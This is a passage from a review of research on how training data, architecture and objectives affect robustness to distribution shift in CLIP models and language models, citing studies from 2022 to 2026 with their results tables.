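The two models in the table trained on original captions differ only in training length, so a straight line through their results approximates the relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift for that data. At 33.6% on ImageNet, the line gives 27.6% under shift, 0.4 points below the combined dataset's actual result. Extended to 45.6%, it gives 37.1%, 0.2 points above the actual result. Two models are too few for a firm estimate, but the differences are small and in opposite directions, so there is no sign that the combined data led to higher accuracy under shift at the same ImageNet accuracy.

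The gain in accuracy itself is better supported, and it depended on letting different images into the dataset. It did not come simply from having more pairs, because an equally large set of original captions, made by loosening the filter, reached only 26.7% on ImageNet. Translation alone did not explain it either, because accuracy fell from 31.6% to 30.4% when the team translated the captions of the images already selected without filtering again.

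The captions mattered too. Keeping the newly selected images but replacing their translated captions with ones from a captioning model cut ImageNet accuracy from 32.9% to 28.3%. The team treated this test as exploratory because the captioning model had been trained on little multilingual data and may have produced poor captions for those images.

On GeoDE, a set of photographs of common objects from six world regions, translated captions raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for African images, the largest gain for any region. These results support the case for including non-English data whether or not it changes effective robustness.

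### Rewriting captions and documents

Two other studies tried to repair discarded data, and neither tested effective robustness. In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023), Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues used an image-captioning model to write new captions for images whose original text was uninformative. Adding the best of these captions to filtered web captions beat DataComp's strongest earlier method by 2 points on ImageNet with a pool of 128 million image-text pairs.

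*Recycling the Web* (2025) applied the same idea to text, using a language model to rewrite web documents and keeping the best tenth of the results. Adding these documents to filtered web text raised a 7-billion-parameter language model's average score on 22 tasks from 42.0 to 44.5, according to Nguyen's dissertation. Filtering a pool of web text twice as large instead raised the score only to 42.5.

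### Five meanings of "diversity"

Across this body of work, "diversity" refers to several different properties of data, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

| What varies | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The images, in a broad contrast between Flickr and ImageNet | Fang and colleagues, 2022 | More effective robustness with Flickr |
| The number of web sources in a mixture | *Quality Not Quantity*, 2022 | Less effective robustness than the best single source |
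| The number of classes, or of subtypes within each class | Ramanujan and colleagues, 2023 | No difference in effective robustness after fine-tuning |
| The wording of captions | Nguyen and colleagues, 2023 | Higher ImageNet accuracy with more varied captions |
| The languages and cultures that the data comes from | Nguyen and colleagues, 2024 | Higher accuracy, but no test of effective robustness |

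The captioning study measured variety by the number of distinct three-word sequences in a million captions. One captioning model produced 2.72 million of them, and CLIP trained on its captions reached 28.1% on ImageNet. After the same model was fine-tuned for captioning, it produced 1.97 million, and CLIP reached 22.7%. The team suggested that the loss of variety caused the drop, but did not test this separately. However, the less varied captions were better for training CLIP to match photographs with descriptions.

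Only the first three rows concern effective robustness. Of these, only the first shows a benefit, and variety may not be the cause. Ramanujan and colleagues suggested that diversity might stop helping once a dataset has enough of it, and noted that their result would not hold for a dataset made by repeating one image. Nguyen's experiments therefore give good reasons to include neglected data, but they do not show that more diversity generally improves effective robustness.

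### The position in the 2026 dissertation

*Data as Foundation* combines the mixing, multilingual, captioning and rewriting studies into one argument about choosing pretraining data. Nguyen treats quality as the founding principle, citing the 2022 mixing results. Later filters improved quality but discarded much useful data, so Nguyen also calls diversity "a first-order principle" and recommends recovering that data where possible.

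The two principles are compatible if diversity means including useful content that filters wrongly exclude, but they conflict if it means drawing on as many sources as possible.

None of the dissertation's four main chapters covers the fine-tuning study. That study limits the dissertation's strongest claim, that the number of training examples does not affect the line. The claim fits the zero-shot experiments, but it cannot extend unchanged to models pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another, because on iWildCam the number of pretraining images did affect the line.

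In the closing chapter, Nguyen notes that researchers often look for a good data mixture by training many small models, but cautions that more recent work on language models has found that the best mixture for a small model may not suit a larger one. The 2022 results concerned lines, not overall performance, so this finding does not directly contradict them. But a dataset builder needs high accuracy as well as a good line, and small experiments may be a poor guide to accuracy.

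A similar problem had already appeared in the captioning study. Adding machine-written captions to DataComp's best filtered dataset raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points with a pool of 400 million pairs, but by only 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that at that scale machine-written captions become repetitive and the choice of images starts to matter more than caption quality.

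## Other researchers' tests of the claim, 2022 to 2026

Nearly all the zero-shot results so far measure CLIP's robustness relative to its accuracy on ImageNet. That comparison suits classifiers trained on ImageNet, but CLIP models learn from other data, and much of their apparent advantage depends on using ImageNet as the reference.

### One reference test set or two

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC or LAION. The paper criticizes work from a group that includes one of its own co-authors, Ludwig Schmidt. For each web source, the team built a second reference test set by matching captions to ImageNet class names and holding some of the matched images out of training.

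On a plot of ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models, as Fang and colleagues had found. The order reversed when ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against accuracy on the YFCC test set instead.

Which model looks more robust can depend on the test set used as the baseline. Suppose, as an invented example, that an ImageNet classifier scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on the YFCC test set, a CLIP model trained on YFCC scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on YFCC, and both score 45% on some shifted images. With ImageNet as the baseline, CLIP looks more robust because it loses only 5 points while the classifier loses 25. The result reverses with YFCC as the baseline, because the classifier then starts from the lower score.

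The team's solution was to predict shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies, x and y, at once:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is one of the usual rescalings, and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted numbers. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy is above it. The team fitted the plane to models trained on ImageNet, on web data and on mixtures of the two. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, for the comparison with LAION.

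| Shifted test set | ImageNet models, one reference | LAION models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references | LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −1.2 | +1.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.5 | +9.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.6 | +8.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | −1.9 | +4.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | −5.1 | +6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An 11-point gap between the two groups disappeared. For YFCC models, average effective robustness fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. The plane also predicted much better than the line, with R² on ImageNet-R rising from 0.22 to 0.98 for the models in the table and their mixtures. It did less well on some larger models that the team had not used to fit it. OpenCLIP's LAION models still had 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8.

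*Interpreting CLIP* acknowledges this finding but keeps ImageNet as its reference. It reports that zero-shot CLIP models are the most robust, both by effective robustness and by a simpler measure, the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps under shift. Using ImageNet as the reference is reasonable for judging how far ImageNet accuracy can be trusted on other images, but it doesn't answer the objection that the comparison favours models trained on other data.

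A better reply is that if two reference accuracies predict shifted accuracy for all these models, the training method adds little once the data is accounted for, which is close to what Nguyen argues. The second reference may also remove some of the effect it is meant to isolate. Shi and colleagues assumed that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION are much closer to one another than any of them is to a set of sketches. But LAION contains millions of drawings, so a test set taken from it probably contains some too, and adjusting for accuracy on that set would partly adjust for skill at recognising drawings. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that the "shifted" sets might be more familiar to web-trained models.

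The study compared each web source with ImageNet but did not compare the web sources with one another, so it did not retest Nguyen's finding that sources differ. The method also requires knowing the training data, so no one can apply it to OpenAI's original models.

### Removing what resembles the test

If CLIP does well on sketches because it trained on sketches, it should do worse on them when trained without them. Two studies tested this and reached different conclusions because they removed different data from the training set.

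Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed only the training images that closely matched test images. They started with LAION-400M, cut it to about 200 million images by dropping near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. They measured similarity by comparing the numbers a CLIP image encoder produced for each image. For every picture in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted any LAION image that was even more similar to the picture, so the remaining data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training set is.

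This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the data. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% for one trained on all the data. The trend line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% at the same ImageNet accuracy. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing like them and up to 69% when it contained duplicates, so similarity mattered, but close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained models.

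However, the deletions left many drawings in the training data. For a sketch of a dog in the test set, they would remove similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of cats.

A year later, the same group removed a whole style of image from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated "natural" images, which keep fine textures, from "renditions", such as sketches and paintings, whose textures are flat or simplified. The group labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on most of them, and kept only the images that the classifiers could sort with 98% precision. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out the majority, which were ambiguous. The group also applied the classifiers to the earlier study's pruned dataset and found that at least 6.4% of its images were renditions.

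The team then trained CLIP models on datasets of equal size and tested them on the usual test sets, after removing images of the wrong style from those sets.

| Training data, 57 million pairs | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

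The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on the random sample. The strict sorting had also removed collages, pictures of text and other mixed cases, any of which might have helped, but adding back only the renditions (middle row) restored the lost accuracy. On most rendition tests, the natural-only model's accuracy stayed at around 0.4 times that of a model trained on a random sample of the same size, from 4 million to 57 million training pairs, so nothing in that range suggests that more photographs would close the gap.

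This is good evidence for "data determines". The architecture, loss and dataset size were the same in every row, and the content of the images determined the result. It also fits Nguyen's theory, in which a source's slope depends on how well its direction agrees with that of the shifted test set. But many people cared about robustness because they hoped a model would cope with conditions nobody had prepared it for, and this result weakens that hope. If a model handles sketches because it has seen millions of drawings, that gives little reason to expect it to handle a kind of image missing from its data.

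CLIP kept some of its robustness when trained only on natural images. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet models), its effective robustness was about the same as that of CLIP trained on all of LAION, so drawings can't explain the advantage on those sets. The cause might be a general benefit of varied photographs, or LAION might contain plenty of odd viewpoints and backgrounds. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected their finding to hold for other kinds of image but tested it only for renditions. They did find some transfer between styles, since models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

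The results also make it more likely that Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch in Nguyen's comparison of sources because of its drawings, though nobody sorted Shutterstock's images to check. They show a kind of mixing that works better than combining whole websites. Replacing 13 million photographs with images of a style the dataset lacked lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point and more than doubled accuracy on renditions. This resembles the selection of subsets that Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2022.

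### Architecture, objective and captions

Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) posed the most direct challenge to the idea that architecture hardly matters. In *CLIMP*, they replaced the transformers in both of CLIP's encoders with Mamba networks. A transformer compares every part of an input with every other part, while a Mamba network processes the input in order and updates a running memory. They reported that CLIMP scored up to 2.0 points higher than the best transformer on average across five ImageNet variants, and concluded that architecture can matter more for robustness than the scale of the data.

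Every model in the comparison trained on CC-12M with the same settings, so the image-caption data was fixed, but the text encoders' pretraining data was not. The text encoders were language models that other teams had already trained, LLaMA for the transformers and Mamba for CLIMP. When the team swapped them, the ranking of the image encoders changed. With LLaMA as the text encoder for both, the Mamba image encoder averaged 26.1% on 28 classification datasets, below the best transformer's 27.3%. With the older Mamba-1 text encoder for both, the Mamba image encoder led by 29.6% to 28.1%. Shabtay and colleagues see this as a synergy between matching architectures, which is possible, but two models are too few to distinguish that from a lucky pairing.

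The main results are also accuracies, not effective robustness. The table compares the best transformer with the version of CLIMP that uses the newer Mamba-2 text encoder.

| Test set | CLIMP | Best transformer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 40.7% | +2.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 37.0% | 34.4% | +2.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6% | 47.8% | −1.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6% | 16.3% | −0.7 |
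| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0% | 27.4% | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-O | 49.8% | 40.1% | +9.7 |

CLIMP scores 2.8 points higher than the transformer on ImageNet itself, so it should also do somewhat better under distribution shift. It does on ImageNetV2, by about the expected amount. On the next three sets it does slightly worse, which, if anything, suggests lower effective robustness. Without ImageNet-O, its average lead is 0.1 points.

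ImageNet-O is an unusual test to use here. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, use it to test whether a model can tell that an image belongs to none of the classes it knows. A 9.7-point lead on ImageNet-O may well come from the architecture, but it is not evidence that Mamba networks fall on a higher line for the natural shifts in Nguyen's argument.

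Tu and colleagues tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models and found broader support for the data-centred view. They compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs that people had tagged for features such as unusual pose, shape or background. Models trained on LAION followed a different trend from models trained on OpenAI's data. LAION models were more robust to unusual shapes, and OpenAI's to unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend, and this was a much wider range of sizes than Nguyen's group had tested. Architecture did make a difference on synthetic shifts, which the claim about natural shifts doesn't cover. When the team altered images with effects such as a shifted focus or motion blur, convolutional networks were more robust than transformers.

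The evidence that the training objective matters is stronger, and some of it comes from Shi and colleagues' own results. They evaluated two sets of models that another team had trained on YFCC, one with CLIP's usual objective and the other with SLIP, which adds SimCLR's image-only training. Average effective robustness was −1.3 points for CLIP and +3.2 for SLIP with two reference test sets, and 5.4 and 10.6 with ImageNet alone. SLIP was about 5 points ahead in both cases, although the training images came from the same source.

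Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because SimCLR's altered copies of images might count as a change to the training distribution. But if every technique that transforms the images counts as a change to the data, the claim that data determines robustness becomes much harder to test and much less useful to someone choosing a training method. The comparison, together with Fang and colleagues' result for MAE, suggests that the training objective can move a model off the line for its data source.

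In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2024), Xue and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that contrastive training on captions improves robustness in two ways. It helps a model learn features that vary within a class, and it lets details mentioned in the captions of one class improve the learning of others. Both effects reduce reliance on misleading cues common in the training data. If they are right, contrastive training violates the assumption in Nguyen's theorem that algorithms differ only in random error. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept that rich captions seem to contribute to robustness, but still treat the training distribution as the main cause.

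In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), Santurkar and colleagues compared CLIP with image-only training under matched conditions, measuring transfer, or how well the learned features serve new classification tasks. They found that captions help transfer when the dataset is large and its captions are descriptive and consistent, but can hurt it otherwise. This doesn't conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions gave no effective robustness, because transfer and effective robustness are different measures.

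In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues studied classes that are rare in training. Using ImageNet-Captions, they found that more descriptive captions made accuracy depend less on how common a class was. CLIP's training objective also helped, because in a batch of 1,024 pairs the model has to tell apart only the 600 or so classes present, which limits the influence of the most common ones. When Wen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on random subsets of the classes, the classifiers became similarly balanced. Here too, language and the objective clearly affect what a model learns from a dataset, but the evidence that they affect robustness to natural shifts is weaker.

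### Language models

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used language models' losses to test whether training data plays the same role for text as it seems to for images. A model's loss on a text is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next.

To draw a loss-to-loss curve, take one way of training a model, save copies at many points during training, and plot each copy's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. Better models are nearer the bottom left. The curves follow a shifted power law:

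L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that training on this data could reach, and K and κ set the curve's shape. The team then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Across more than 6,000 saved models, changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer (which splits text into units) or switching from a transformer to Mamba made little difference, and changing the model size, context length or the optimisation settings they tried made almost none.

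The resemblance to the CLIP plots is deliberate. In both, more training moves a model along a curve and new data moves it to a different curve. But a loss-to-loss curve has no baseline group or subtraction, so it does not yield a score like effective robustness. Its axes also cover different tasks rather than matched versions of one task. The first is usually loss on general web text, and the second is loss on the correct answers to exam-style or common-sense questions. The curve shows how skill at predicting text carries over to these questions, which is related to robustness but not the same thing. Low loss also doesn't guarantee correct answers, as one Mamba model followed its curve on a science test without ever beating chance.

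The team's direct comparisons of a Llama transformer and a Mamba model show the size of the effects. Each model had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens (units of text) from either FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, or C4, a broader web collection. Lower numbers are better in these comparisons.

| Loss | Llama, FineWeb-Edu | Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | Llama, C4 | Mamba, C4 |
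|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text, average | 3.58 | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.24 | 2.14 | 5.33 | 5.04 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 5.73 | 5.27 | 6.25 | 6.34 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 5.26 | 5.06 | 5.63 | 5.69 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.95 | 2.94 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| All five tests, average | 4.04 | 3.88 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

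The two Llama models are equally good at predicting general text, yet their average test losses differ by 0.74. Switching architecture changes the average by at most 0.16. But most of the data effect comes from MMLU. On ARC-Easy, switching the FineWeb-Edu model from Llama to Mamba changes the loss by 0.46, nearly as much as switching Llama's data does. As with Nguyen's six sources, no dataset is best at everything. FineWeb-Edu gives lower losses on exam and science questions, and C4 gives lower losses on everyday situations.

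Mayilvahanan and colleagues name two possible exceptions. Some ready-made models did not fit the expected curves, perhaps because they use the same weights for their input and output layers. Saunshi and colleagues (2024) changed the training method rather than the data, building a model up gradually from a shallower one, and this markedly changed the relationship between how well the model predicted text and how accurate it was on tasks.
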